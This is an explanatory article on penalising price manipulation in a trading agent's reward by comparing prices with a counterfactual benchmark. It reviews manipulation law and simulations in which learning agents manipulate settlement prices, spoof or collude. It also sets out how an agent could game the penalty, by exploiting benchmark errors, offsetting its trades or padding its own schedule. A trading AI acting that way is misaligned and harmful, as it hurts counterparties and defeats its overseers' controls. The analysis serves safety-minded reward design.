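# Penalising artificial prices in a trading agent's reward by comparison with a counterfactual price

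## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A gap penalty is a proposed term in the reward of a trading agent, a computer program that learns to trade. Such an agent ordinarily learns from its profit, so behaviour that earned money in training becomes more likely afterwards. The gap penalty subtracts from the profit an amount based on the difference between the market price and an estimate of what the price would have been without the agent's orders. It is meant to keep the agent from learning to make money by pushing prices around, which the law treats as manipulation when a person does it on purpose. The proposal faces two obstacles, since nobody ever observes the price that would have prevailed without the agent, and nobody knows what an asset is truly worth, so there is no neutral figure against which to check the market price.

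### Order books, price impact and settlement prices

Most modern exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If an order already in the book meets that price, the two trade at once. Otherwise the new order waits in the book. The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the best bid, and the lowest price among the waiting sell orders is the best offer.

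Suppose the best bid for a share is 50.00, and sellers are offering 100 shares at 50.01, 200 at 50.02 and 500 at 50.05. To get 400 shares immediately, a trader buys the first 300 and then 100 of those at 50.05, paying 50.025 on average. The best offer is now 50.05, so the midpoint between bid and offer has risen from 50.005 to 50.025. That two-cent rise is price impact, the price change that a trader's own orders cause. If new sellers soon offer shares near 50.01 again, the impact fades and economists call it transient. If other traders suspect that the buyer knew something and raise their own prices, part of the impact remains, and economists call that part permanent.

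Almost every sizeable trader, honest or not, has price impact, and for most of them it is an expense. A pension fund buying a large block of shares drives up the price of the shares it has yet to buy. But a trader who also has an outside position, meaning something whose payoff depends on that same price, may willingly take a small loss on the shares to gain more on that position.

Settlement prices create outside positions on a very large scale. A settlement price, often called a financial benchmark in the literature, is a published price or index that determines what other contracts pay. The best-known example is LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from one another. It supported more than $300 trillion of loans, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019). Its administrators computed it from figures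 reported by the banks, which had a stake in the result. After the scandal that followed, regulators and market participants pushed for replacements computed from real transactions. Traders can still manipulate a transaction-based price, but they have to do it by trading rather than by false reporting. Allegations of manipulation arose in 2014 over a major set of currency rates and in 2018 over the VIX, an index of US stock-market volatility. In the currency case, US and British regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion.

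### When a price is artificial in law

The US test for price manipulation comes from the law on commodities and the contracts based on them, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. In the release accompanying its 2011 rules, the CFTC restated four elements that earlier cases had settled: the accused was able to influence market prices, an artificial price existed, the accused caused it, and the accused specifically intended to cause an artificial price. A price is artificial if it does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand.

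The wording of the intent element comes from *In re Indiana Farm Bureau*, a 1982 Commission decision. It requires proof that the accused acted with the "purpose or conscious object" of producing a price that legitimate supply and demand would not have produced. Marcus and Kneller (2019), in *Manipulation Law Under the Commodity Exchange Act*, a set of lawyers' training slides, quote the Commission's reasoning that intent separates ordinary business conduct from manipulation, and that without a clear line a court could condemn innocent trading in hindsight. The distinction is hardest to draw in what they call open-market manipulation, where the trades are genuine, the trader bears real market risk, and the warning signs lie outside the trades, in a position in a related market or in orders timed to affect a settlement price.

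The strictness of the intent requirement matters a good deal for a learning program. The CFTC stated that recklessness is not enough under Rule 180.2, which covers price manipulation without fraud. Recklessness is enough under the companion Rule 180.1, and the agency need not show an artificial price, but the conduct must involve fraud or deception. It is therefore hard to apply either rule to a firm whose agent moves a settlement price through real purchases when no developer wanted that result. In the 2011 rulemaking, one commenter, PMAA, favoured a recklessness standard, particularly because of algorithmic manipulation, and wanted it to bring heavier duties of diligence for firms that run automated systems. The CFTC kept specific intent for Rule 180.2 and declined requests for closer supervision of automated trading as beyond the scope of the rulemaking.

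Proving that a price was artificial can be easy or very hard. The CFTC's example of an easy case is *Di Placido*, in which a trader violated bids and offers (bought above the lowest offer or sold below the highest bid) to move a volume-weighted settlement price. An artificial price is a "reasonably probable consequence" of such conduct, and the agency may not need an extensive economic study to prove it. When the conduct is less blatant, the agency may have to use economic analysis to show that something other than normal supply and demand affected the price. The CFTC failed to prove artificiality in *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018).

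European law uses slightly different wording. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines manipulation to include a transaction, order or other behaviour that secures, or is likely to secure, a price "at an abnormal or artificial level". There is an exception if the person responsible establishes both that their reasons were legitimate and that the behaviour conformed with an accepted market practice.

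One of the proposals the CFTC rejected in 2011 was a definition of manipulation from economists at the Brattle Group, a consultancy. They defined it as anomalous trades that help set a price, made to profit on other transactions that use that price. The CFTC preferred to weigh all the facts of each case. But the economists' definition is hard to improve on as a description of the mechanism, which researchers at the University of Michigan reproduced in a simulated market.

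### Why a profit reward is not enough

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as the current order book and its own holdings, and takes an action, such as submitting an order to buy. After each action it receives a number, the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, and training adjusts the policy over many practice runs to increase the total reward. The practice usually takes place in a simulator, because mistakes in a real market cost money. In 2026 the trading firm Hudson River Trading described an intern project in which an agent used short-term price signals to decide whether to buy now or wait. The agent practised in a simulator that the firm had built from historical market data.

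The designer of a trading agent chooses its reward, and the agent learns through training how to earn it. If the reward is profit, the agent is rewarded equally for a dollar made by correctly predicting a price rise and a dollar made by causing one. Whether it learns to manipulate prices then depends on whether manipulation is profitable in the market where it trains.

The Michigan experiments, from 2019 and 2022, show a market in which it does. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman simulated an order book for one security, with ten background traders and one would-be manipulator. The security has a fundamental value, meaning what it is worth given all relevant information. At each of 10,000 time steps, this value moves 5 per cent of the way back towards an average of 100,000 and receives a random shock. Traders arrive at random moments, on average once every 200 steps, and trade one unit at a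 time. Each arriving trader sees the fundamental value with some error, typically about 32 in the best-informed of the three simulated markets and about 32,000 in the worst-informed.

The traders also have private reasons to hold more or less of the security, which leads them to trade with one another. They follow what economists call zero-intelligence strategies. Each trader works out what a unit is worth to it, then asks for a price that is better for it by a random margin of 0 to 1,000. If a waiting order already offers a large enough fraction of that gain, the trader accepts it instead.

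At the end of the run the program computes the settlement price, β, as the volume-weighted average price of all the trades. Because every trade is for a single unit, this is just the ordinary average of the transaction prices. The background traders have no interest in β. The manipulator does, and its payoff is

payoff = trading surplus + ψ × β

where trading surplus is what it gains or loses in the market itself and ψ is its outside position, set at either plus 40 or minus 40 units. No trader may hold more than 10 units of the security, long or short, so the outside position is four times the largest stake the manipulator can have in the market. With ψ at plus 40, a rise of 100 in the settlement price is worth 4,000 to it. It comes out ahead as long as the trades that produced the rise cost less than that.

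The manipulator in the 2019 paper did not learn. It behaved like a background trader but shifted its prices by a fixed offset, up if it wanted a higher settlement price and down if it wanted a lower one. It chose the offset from 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, while the background traders chose among five versions of the zero-intelligence strategy. The researchers simulated each combination at least 50,000 times and looked for equilibria, combinations in which no trader would do better by switching. In every setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500. At that offset, a manipulator that wants a higher price bids between 1,500 and 2,500 more for a unit than it believes the unit is worth.

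The agent lost money on its trading, as anyone bidding that way would, but gained more than that on its outside position. Choosing 2,500 over 5,000 also fits the payoff, since each further push loses money on bad trades, and at some point the extra movement in β no longer makes up for the loss.

The background traders did better when the manipulator was active, because it overpaid them or sold to them too cheaply. Shearer and colleagues point out that these traders therefore have no reason to avoid trading with it or to help stop it. The losers are the holders of contracts on the other side of the settlement price, who never appear in the simulated market. Total gains from trading the security also fell, because the manipulator's subsidy drew traders into positions they would not otherwise have wanted.

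An agent that selects "manipulate" from a menu shows that manipulation is profitable, but not that an agent would discover it unprompted. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) addressed that question by testing strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning alongside hand-written ones. It kept the single manipulator, its outside position and the zero-intelligence background traders. In this kind of training, a neural network represents the policy, and any overbidding emerges from repeated play rather than being explicitly programmed. Overall, as in the 2019 results, the manipulator's surplus in the market fell, and its surplus from the settlement price rose by more.

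These experiments are small and fairly old, and their design helps the manipulator. It is one of only eleven traders, a far larger share than most firms have in a busy market, and it is given a large outside position. On the other hand, the background traders never revise their opinion of the security because of a price they see. The manipulator therefore can't rely on followers who mistake its bids for information, and has to move the average through the handful of trades that it makes or displaces. In a market where participants do read the order book, a manipulator has more ways to cheat. According to *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd showed in 2022 that a sufficiently capable learning agent in such a market can accidentally learn to spoof, which means placing orders it intends to cancel in order to give a false picture of demand.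 Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that autonomous reinforcement-learning traders in more recent simulations found ways to collude and even manipulated prices for their own profit.

All this is hard to reconcile with a legal test that depends on purpose. The intent in the 2019 simulation is clear because a programmer wrote the offset, and Shearer and colleagues count the researcher's control over whether a trader intends to manipulate among the advantages of simulation. A learned policy has no such line of code. Its developers may have asked only for profit, and it is at best unclear what the "conscious object" of a neural network would be. Simulation also let the researchers run the market again with manipulation ruled out and compare the results. An investigator looking at a real trading day cannot do that, and so lacks this comparison when trying to establish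 artificiality and causation, the third and fourth elements of the legal test.

### The penalty as a formula

A developer can try to deal with the problem earlier, in the reward. In its basic form the proposal is

reward = profit − c × |P − B|

P is the observed price. B is the counterfactual benchmark, an estimate of the price the market would have shown under some stated alternative to the agent's conduct. The most common alternative is that the agent placed no orders, which gives the no-trade price. The difference P − B is the measured gap. The vertical bars denote its absolute value, so the agent is penalised equally for pushing a price down or up. The number c sets how heavy the penalty is.

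Profit is an amount of money and the gap is an amount of money per unit of the asset, so c has to be a quantity of the asset and can be compared directly with an outside position. The Michigan manipulator, for example, has an outside position of 40 units. Here P is the settlement price, and B is assumed for now to be exactly right. Raising the settlement price by 100 earns 4,000 on the outside position. With c at 25, the charge is 2,500, which leaves 1,500 to set against the trading losses, and a smaller increase may still be worthwhile. With c at 40, the charge cancels the whole gain and the trading losses remain, so the agent does better to leave the price alone.

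B will not be exactly right, however. Write P₀ for the actual no-trade price. The true gap is P − P₀, and the difference between the measured gap and the true gap is the benchmark error:

(P − B) − (P − P₀) = P₀ − B

Suppose the settlement price is 100,300, the estimate B is 100,000, and the price without the agent would have been 100,200 because good news arrived during the day. The agent moved the price by 100 but is penalised for 300. If the estimate had been 100,300, the agent would have received no penalty for the same effect on the price. Random errors, which change unpredictably from one trade to the next, make the reward noisier and learning slower. Systematic errors, which recur for the same kind of trade, are more dangerous. Training on the penalised reward gives the agent an incentive to settle on trades for which the estimate errs in its favour, and it can do so without planning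 to.

The formula leaves out much of the four-element legal test. It has no term for intent, which is its main attraction for a system whose intentions nobody can establish. Ability to influence the price needs no separate proof, because an agent without that ability produces no true gap. A court examines causation and artificiality separately, but the formula combines them in a single subtraction, so it treats any price change the agent causes as artificial. The pension fund buying its large block of shares also changes the price, but on most views the resulting price is legitimate because the fund's demand is real. The basic formula would penalise an agent for that purchase at the same rate as for a manipulative one. The no-trade price is also only the price without this particular agent, so it can itself be far from fundamental value, for instance because somebody else is manipulating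 the market. The formula then penalises an agent for trading the price back towards fundamental value.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a trading agent with exactly this penalty, though researchers have put other penalties into trading agents' rewards. The Michigan results show that the problem exists, but researchers have yet to test whether the subtraction would prevent it when B is imperfect and the agent adapts to the imperfections.

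Warnings from the Bank of England in 2026 give the matter some urgency. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said that autonomous trading agents might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that such agents could behave collusively (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee said that increasingly autonomous AI was spreading across payments, trading and investment services, and warned that it could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

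## Choosing the price to compare with

A developer must decide which counterfactual a benchmark should describe before estimating it. The usual choice is the no-trade price. The developer could instead use the price that would have resulted if the agent had traded harmlessly, for example by following a hedging schedule written in advance. A third option is to compare the observed price with fundamental value, which doesn't require a counterfactual. These benchmarks would give different results for the same trade even if the developer knew each one exactly.

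### One purchase by three kinds of buyer

In this example, a stock trades at 100.00 before an agent buys 50,000 shares over the day, and it closes at 100.20. No news comes out, so without the agent the close would have been 100.00. For simplicity, the price rises linearly by 0.04 for every 10,000 shares the agent buys, so the agent pays 100.10 on average.

The agent might be an informed buyer that has correctly worked out that the stock is worth 100.50 and can expect to make about 20,000 on the purchase. It might be a hedger, trading for a dealer that has sold call options and needs the shares because their gains would offset what it would owe the option holders if the stock rose. Or it might be a manipulator with an outside position of 1,000,000 units whose payout depends on the closing price.

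Suppose the stock is worth exactly 100.00, so the hedger and the manipulator both overpay for their shares by about 5,000 in total. The price rise hurts the hedger, a dealer that now owes more on its options, but it earns the manipulator 200,000.

An outside position twenty times the size of the purchase is plausible. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives a few examples where the volume of contracts is between 3 and 50 times the volume of trade that determines the settlement price. In Zhang's own example, a trader with contracts on 10 million units of natural gas buys 2 million units of physical gas and raises the price from $3 to $5. The trader gains $20 million on the contracts and overpays for the gas by at most $4 million.

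### Moving a price and making it artificial

All three agents moved the price 0.20 from the no-trade price, so they receive the same penalty. But the informed buyer narrowed the gap between the price and fundamental value from 0.50 to 0.30, while the other two opened a gap of 0.20 where there was none. Comparison with the no-trade price therefore indicates how far an agent moved the market, but not whether it moved the price toward fundamental value or away from it.

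US courts treat whether trading moved a price and whether that price was artificial as separate questions. The defendants in *CFTC v. Wilson* traded a futures contract on interest-rate swaps, and their trading moved its price in favour of positions they already held, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard*, a law firm's summary. The CFTC still failed to show that the price was artificial, because the court rejected its argument that bids structured to affect settlement prices were enough. A penalty based on the no-trade price would have applied to the full price movement.

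The informed buyer is the hardest case for penalising all price impact, because the buyer's knowledge gets into the price through the permanent part of that impact. But the price path alone does not distinguish an informed buyer from a manipulator. Other participants cannot see why somebody is buying, so a manipulator that buys in the same way as an informed trader can produce the same lasting rise, as Pirrong explained in *Energy Market Manipulation* (2010).

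A charge on all price impact therefore discourages the trading that brings information into prices. If the penalty were just large enough to cancel the manipulator's gain of 200,000, the informed buyer would also owe 200,000 on a trade from which it expected to make 20,000, and would do better not to trade. The stock would then close at 100.00, further from its value than if the buyer had traded. A lighter penalty might only reduce the informed purchase, but it would leave the manipulator with a profit.

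Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues (2019) suggest in *The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act* that unwarranted antitrust claims, which carry triple damages, could lead market participants to withhold legitimate trades. The market would then lose liquidity, making it easier for the remaining manipulators to move prices. This is a prediction rather than a finding. A penalty that deterred a single agent from legitimate trades would hardly reduce a market's liquidity, but the effect would be larger if many firms trained their agents with the same penalty.

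The no-trade price still has some merit, because a developer can define it without knowing what the stock is worth or why the agent bought it, and a cautious firm may accept an agent that trades too little. But the informed buyer already pays for its impact through worse prices on later shares, and the penalty penalises it again for the same movement.

### Comparing with fundamental value

Nobody can observe fundamental value outside a simulation, where the programmer sets it, so it is hard to use in real markets even though it seems the obvious price to compare with. In *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to simulated investors' rewards for deviation from fundamental value. The penalty adds up the proportional gaps since the market price last crossed the fundamental value, giving recent gaps more weight, so it grows when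 the stock stays overpriced or underpriced for a long time. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted the agents to learn collectively that prices tend to fluctuate around fundamental value, and were not trying to stop manipulation.

As a charge for misconduct, this has the odd property that every agent pays for the gap, whoever caused it. An agent that sat out the whole day would pay because the informed buyer's stock was too cheap. To isolate the agent's own contribution, a developer would have to calculate how much it changed the distance from fundamental value:

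|P − V| − |P₀ − V|

Here P is the observed price, V is the fundamental value and P₀ is the no-trade price. For the informed buyer, the result is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, which is a credit. The hedger and the manipulator are each charged on 0.20. The calculation still needs V and now also needs P₀, and the developer can observe neither.

It also treats the hedger exactly like the manipulator. The hedger's demand carries no information about what the stock is worth, but it is as real as the pension fund's. Ledgerwood and colleagues define manipulation as causing supply or demand to deviate artificially from economic fundamentals, and a dealer's need to cover its options is arguably one of those fundamentals.

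### Comparing with harmless trading

One response to these problems is to set the benchmark B to the price that would have resulted if the agent had traded acceptably, and to penalise only the excess over it. Suppose the hedger's stated schedule is to buy 50,000 shares, which makes B 100.20. If it buys that amount, it receives no penalty. If it buys 60,000, the close is 100.24 and it is penalised for the gap of 0.04. The manipulator has no hedge to carry out, so its schedule is empty and it is penalised for the full 0.20.

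Zhang's work offers a more principled way to decide what is harmless. Zhang defines manipulation as the effect of contract positions on a trader's decisions in the underlying asset. The natural comparison is then the same trader, with the same needs and opinions, but without the outside position. In Zhang's model, traders submit bids to an auction that sets the settlement price, and the quantity a trader wants at a given price is

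d/(κ + d) × own demand + κ/(κ + d) × outside position − an amount that grows with the price

The number κ is how many more units the trader would want if the price fell by one, and d is how many more units everyone else would supply if the price rose by one. Setting the outside position to zero removes only the manipulative part of the bid.

In a competitive market, κ/(κ + d) is roughly the trader's share of the market's total capacity to absorb the asset when its price changes. With an outside position of 1,000,000 units, the manipulator in the stock example wants about 50,000 more shares at any given price, which fits a share of one-twentieth. Zhang estimated that the largest trader's share ranged from about a tenth to a third across US futures markets, so the example is fairly mild.

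Taken literally, though, this comparison penalises the hedger, which buys shares only because the dealer has sold options. Without the options it would buy nothing and B would be 100.00, so it would be penalised for a gap of 0.20. In a footnote, Zhang considers a similar case, where traders replace expiring contracts with an equal position in the asset. Zhang does not count this as manipulation, because traders with no influence on the price might do it too.

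That suggests asking what the agent would have bought if it had no influence on the price, rather than if it had no outside position. The hedger would still buy its 50,000 shares, but the manipulator would have no reason to buy any. Under a similar legal definition, which Perdue proposed in 1987 and Zhang quotes, conduct is manipulative if it would be uneconomic and irrational "absent an effect on market price".

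| Comparison | Informed buyer | Hedger | Manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-trade price | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Price under a schedule written that morning | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Price if the agent had no outside position | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Price if the agent ignored its own impact | about 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Change in distance from fundamental value | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The informed buyer is penalised under a morning schedule because a purchase that depends on what the agent learns at noon can't be scheduled that morning. If the buyer ignored its own effect on the price, it would buy more than it does, by about 5 per cent for a trader with a one-twentieth share in Zhang's model. B would then be about 100.21, and because the penalty uses an absolute value, the buyer would incur a small penalty for buying less.

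Another weakness of removing the outside position is that some manipulators don't have one. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market to make round trips, meaning sequences of trades that begin and end with no holding. Its only source of expected profit was its own effect on the price. At intermediate volatility it found profitable round trips even from quite limited data, but at high volatility neither it nor the methods they compared it with could do so. An agent like this would trade the same way under Zhang's comparison, so its gap would be zero. If the comparison instead made the agent ignore its own impact, it would have no reason to make the round trip, and a gap would appear.

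Ignoring impact therefore gives the answers most people would want, but the developer must work out what the agent would have done in a market it never faced. The developer could train a second copy of the agent in a simulator where its orders don't move the price, then run that copy's orders through the ordinary simulator to obtain B. The benchmark would depend heavily on how the second copy's training turned out.

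A written schedule is easier, but the agent can't be allowed to write it, because it would earn more by asking for 100,000 shares than by asking for 50,000. The firm has a milder version of the same conflict of interest. An exchange or regulator may have no such conflict, but it knows much less about the dealer's clients and risks.

Records that exist for other reasons, such as client orders, are probably the best starting point. End, Haas and Leonard (2026), in *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters*, recommend something similar for investigations of trading before an auction that sets a published price. Clients often ask a dealer to buy for them "at the fix", which is whatever price the auction produces. The dealer commonly starts buying beforehand to limit its risk, and those purchases may push the price up. This looks just like manipulation on a chart, so they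 would examine the dealer's order book before calling the trading suspicious.

The schedule also has to specify times, since buying 50,000 shares in the last minute can affect the close very differently from buying them over a day. Trading near the close can be proper. End and colleagues point out that an index fund that receives new money during the day has good reason to buy as near the close as possible, because it has to match the closing price. Comparing the fund's trades with a schedule that spread every purchase evenly would penalise it for following its mandate.

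Even a good schedule can be out of date by the afternoon. A dealer that has sold call options needs more shares when the stock rises and fewer when it falls, and must adjust more often in volatile markets. Suppose the hedging requirement rises from 50,000 shares to 80,000. The agent's purchases now add 0.32 to the price, and it is penalised for a gap of 0.12 even though the dealer needed the extra shares. Suppose instead that some clients cancel their options and the requirement drops to 20,000. The schedule still allows 50,000, so the agent can raise the close by 0.12 with purchases the dealer doesn't need and receive no penalty. If the firm also has an outside position, training will reward the agent for doing so.

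A formula that ties the permitted holding to the options outstanding and the stock price would adapt better than a fixed number. But an unnecessary purchase by the agent raises the stock price, which raises the permitted holding, permitting part of that purchase. To prevent this, the developer would have to use in the formula the prices that would have occurred under the schedule, which are also unobserved. The agent must also have no influence over which options the dealer sells, or it could create the need that justifies its purchases.

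### What to hold fixed over time

"Without the agent's orders" can mean that the agent never traded at all, or only that it skipped its latest order. AI researchers faced the same choice when they tried to penalise side effects, meaning unnecessary disruption that an agent causes while doing its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated such a penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it:

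reward − β × deviation of the current state from the baseline state

The gap penalty has the same form, with c in place of β and the absolute price difference as the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues tested different combinations on simple learning agents in small grid worlds.

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which for a trading agent would be the morning's price. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three deviation measures, agents with this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt, because the customer's meal would have counted as a change. A trading agent penalised for any departure from the morning's price would similarly have a reason to sell after good news, to hold the price down.

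The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. News affects both the actual and the counterfactual history, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. But this baseline can reward offsetting, in which the agent reverses its own useful work to reduce the penalty. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. A sixth version gave mixed results.

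In the trading equivalent, the hedger buys its 50,000 shares at 10:00, and the developer penalises the gap from the never-traded price every half hour until the close at 16:00. If the rise of 0.20 lasts, the agent is penalised for it twelve times. If the penalty is large enough, the agent does better by selling the shares, which returns the price to 100.00 and leaves the dealer unhedged. The informed buyer has a similar incentive, and selling would remove its information from the price. Offsetting suits a manipulator especially well if its outside position pays out on an 11:00 price, because it can buy before 11:00, collect its 200,000 and then sell. If the developer measures the gap only at the close, the manipulator incurs no penalty.

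The agent may not even have to sell everything to shrink its measured gap. In the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated, the permanent impact of an order is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.1, so an order for 15 units, the largest they allowed, moves the price only about 1.31 times as far as an order for one unit. After buying 15 units at once, an agent could sell one, reverse about three-quarters of the price rise and keep the other 14. The power of 0.1 is a severe assumption, but with a power of 0.5 the single sale would still reverse about a quarter of the rise.

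Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise inaction baseline, which at each step compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. If the hedger buys in ten orders of 5,000 shares, each raising the price by 0.02, the penalty covers a total rise of 0.20, and there is no further penalty while it holds the shares. Selling them in the same way would add a penalty for another 0.20. This removes the incentive to offset, and all the versions with this baseline performed well in the vase test.

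However, the stepwise baseline misses effects that arrive late. Suppose each order raises the price by 0.005 at once and by another 0.015 over the next few minutes, as other traders notice it. When the later rise comes, the order that caused it is already in both histories, so the comparison doesn't count that rise. Over ten orders, the agent is penalised for only 0.05 of its total effect of 0.20. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with delays by running both histories forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing them at each future step. They had a perfect model of their grid worlds, but no trading firm has a perfect model of its market.

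The agent also gets no penalty for harm that would happen anyway if it did nothing. Their example is a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car will crash, so an agent at the wheel gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. In an order book, doing nothing leaves earlier orders in place. An agent that spoofs with a huge buy order may get a penalty when it submits the order, but it gets none for each minute it fails to cancel. It also gets no further penalty while a price it has already moved stays where it is. If the impact lasts and the outside position pays out every day, the manipulator is penalised once for the rise to 100.20 and profits from it daily.

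Krakovna and colleagues attribute the absence of offsetting to timing, since the agent is penalised for each change once, when it receives the reward. A developer could copy that timing while keeping the never-traded price, and penalise the gap only when a settlement price determines a payout. Selling after that moment would not reduce the penalty, and selling before it would lower the settlement price as well as the penalty. This is workable for an agent with one contract and one closing price. A firm whose positions pay out on dozens of prices through the day would have to apply the penalty at each of them, and the hedger would again be penalised many times for a single purchase.

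## Working without a known fundamental value

Whichever counterfactual a developer picks, the penalty needs a number for B, and the developer can't check that number against a record of what the asset was worth that day, because none exists. Collecting more data doesn't help. A share's fundamental value depends on the dividends it will pay and on the return investors require for waiting and bearing risk. The dividends lie in the future, and nobody can observe the required return.

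A standard valuation formula divides next year's expected dividend by the required return minus the dividend's expected growth rate. If investors expect a dividend of 5.00 next year and growth of 2 per cent a year after that, and they require a return of 7 per cent, the share is worth

5.00 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02) = 100.00

The answer is 125.00 at a required return of 6 per cent and 83.33 at 8 per cent. At 6.99 per cent it is 100.20, so an error of one-hundredth of a percentage point shifts the answer by as much as the manipulator in the earlier example moved the close by buying 50,000 shares.

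### Testing a price and a model together

Eugene Fama raised the general difficulty in a 1970 review of research on market efficiency, and by his 1991 sequel he was calling it the joint-hypothesis problem. A researcher needs a model of the right price to test whether a price is right, so every test is a joint test of the market and the model. If the share above trades at 125 and the model gives 100, either the market or the model may be wrong. The model might be wrong because investors require a 6 per cent return, for example. Waiting for the actual dividends doesn't settle the question, because they are only one of the many outcomes investors had to allow for when they set the price.

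Fischer Black, another financial economist, suggested in "Noise" (1986) calling a market efficient if its price is more than half of value and less than twice value. A share worth 100 could then trade at 51 or at 199 in an efficient market. Black admitted that the factor of two was arbitrary, and he thought almost all markets met this standard at least 90 per cent of the time. That estimate was a judgement based on experience rather than measurement, since anyone testing it would face Fama's problem.

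A gap of 0.20 is very small compared with that range, but a developer may still be able to measure a change in price without knowing the right level, because the change in an asset's value over an hour is usually much smaller than the uncertainty about that value. The usual substitutes all rely on this. Each takes a price from another time or market and assumes that, after some adjustment, it differs from the observed price only because of the agent's trading.

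### Prices from other times and other markets

The simplest substitute is the price just before the agent starts trading, which assumes that the price would otherwise have stayed the same. Over a few seconds, that is often close enough. Over longer periods, other things move the price, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the time. If a stock at 100.00 typically moves by 1.56 over a trading day of 390 minutes, it typically moves by about 0.08 in one minute. If the agent pushes the price by 0.20, the change is therefore easy to distinguish from ordinary movement over a minute, but not over a day.

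The pre-trade price is also a systematically biased counterfactual for an agent that forecasts well. Such an agent buys when the price is about to rise anyway, so the comparison penalises it for rises it predicted but did not cause.

A developer can remove some of the noise by using the wider market. Economists do this in event studies, which estimate how a piece of news affected a share by subtracting the price change that the market's movement would predict. Suppose the developer takes 250 days on which the agent did not trade and fits the line

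stock's return = a + b × market's return + error

The fit gives a = 0 and b = 1.2, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.00 percentage point. The stock closed at 100.00 yesterday. Today the agent buys its 50,000 shares, the market rises by 0.50 per cent, and the stock closes at 100.80. The regression predicts a rise of 1.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 per cent, so B is 100.60 and the measured gap is 0.20. In this invented case that is exactly right, but the developer could not tell. The standard error of the prediction is

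1.00 × √(1 + 1/250 + (0.50 − m)²/S) ≈ 1.00

where m is the market's average return over the 250 days and S is the sum of its squared deviations from that average. (Here m is 0 and the market's daily standard deviation is 1.00 percentage point, so S is about 250.) The second and third terms under the root come from uncertainty about a and b, and more data would shrink them. The 1 comes from the stock's own daily movements, which no amount of past data removes. A 95 per cent range for the no-trade price runs from about 98.6 to 102.6, and the measured gap is a fifth of one standard error.

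Averaging over many days would help if the agent kept behaving the same way, but an average gap of 0.20 would need about 156 such days, more than seven months of trading, to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. An investigator might have that much data on one trader, but a learning agent changes its behaviour as it trains, so its developer may not have 156 comparable days.

The noise harms the penalty more than the standard error alone suggests. The formula takes the absolute value of the gap, so an agent that did nothing all day would be penalised for an average gap of about 0.80, if the errors follow a normal distribution. Moving the price by 0.20 raises that average only to about 0.81. With c at 1,000,000, which would cancel the manipulator's gain if B were exact, moving the price still earns 200,000 on the outside position and adds only about 16,000 to the expected penalty.

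A more closely related instrument would reduce the error. A second class of shares in the same company might track the first with a standard error of 0.05, so a gap of 0.20 would be four standard errors. But a more closely related instrument also picks up more of the agent's effect on the price. If the agent pushes one class up by 0.20, other traders buy the cheaper class, and if that rises by 0.15, the measured gap is only 0.05. The agent could also trade the second class to shift the benchmark.

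Links between markets can also break without manipulation. Bredendiek, Leonard and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims In Energy Markets*, give several examples from natural gas. When an explosion closed a large US export plant in 2022, gas prices fell locally and rose abroad. At the Waha hub in West Texas, where pipelines could not carry away all the gas, prices fell below zero several times, then surged when a new pipeline opened in October 2024. Anyone relying on a regression fitted to the months before either event would have attributed the change to whoever was trading. The three economists work for Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, and address their advice to firms under investigation, but the price movements are documented.

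The counterfactual price could also be estimated from the asset's own past prices, perhaps adjusted for the season. This assumes that the day is an ordinary one. At a gas hub in Oklahoma, the price was around $3 in the first week of February 2021 and averaged $1,193 on 17 February, during Winter Storm Uri. An average of past February prices would not have predicted this rise. Past prices may also reflect the agent's own trading. If the agent has been holding the price up for a month, that month's average is too high, so the measured gap between the actual and counterfactual prices is too small.

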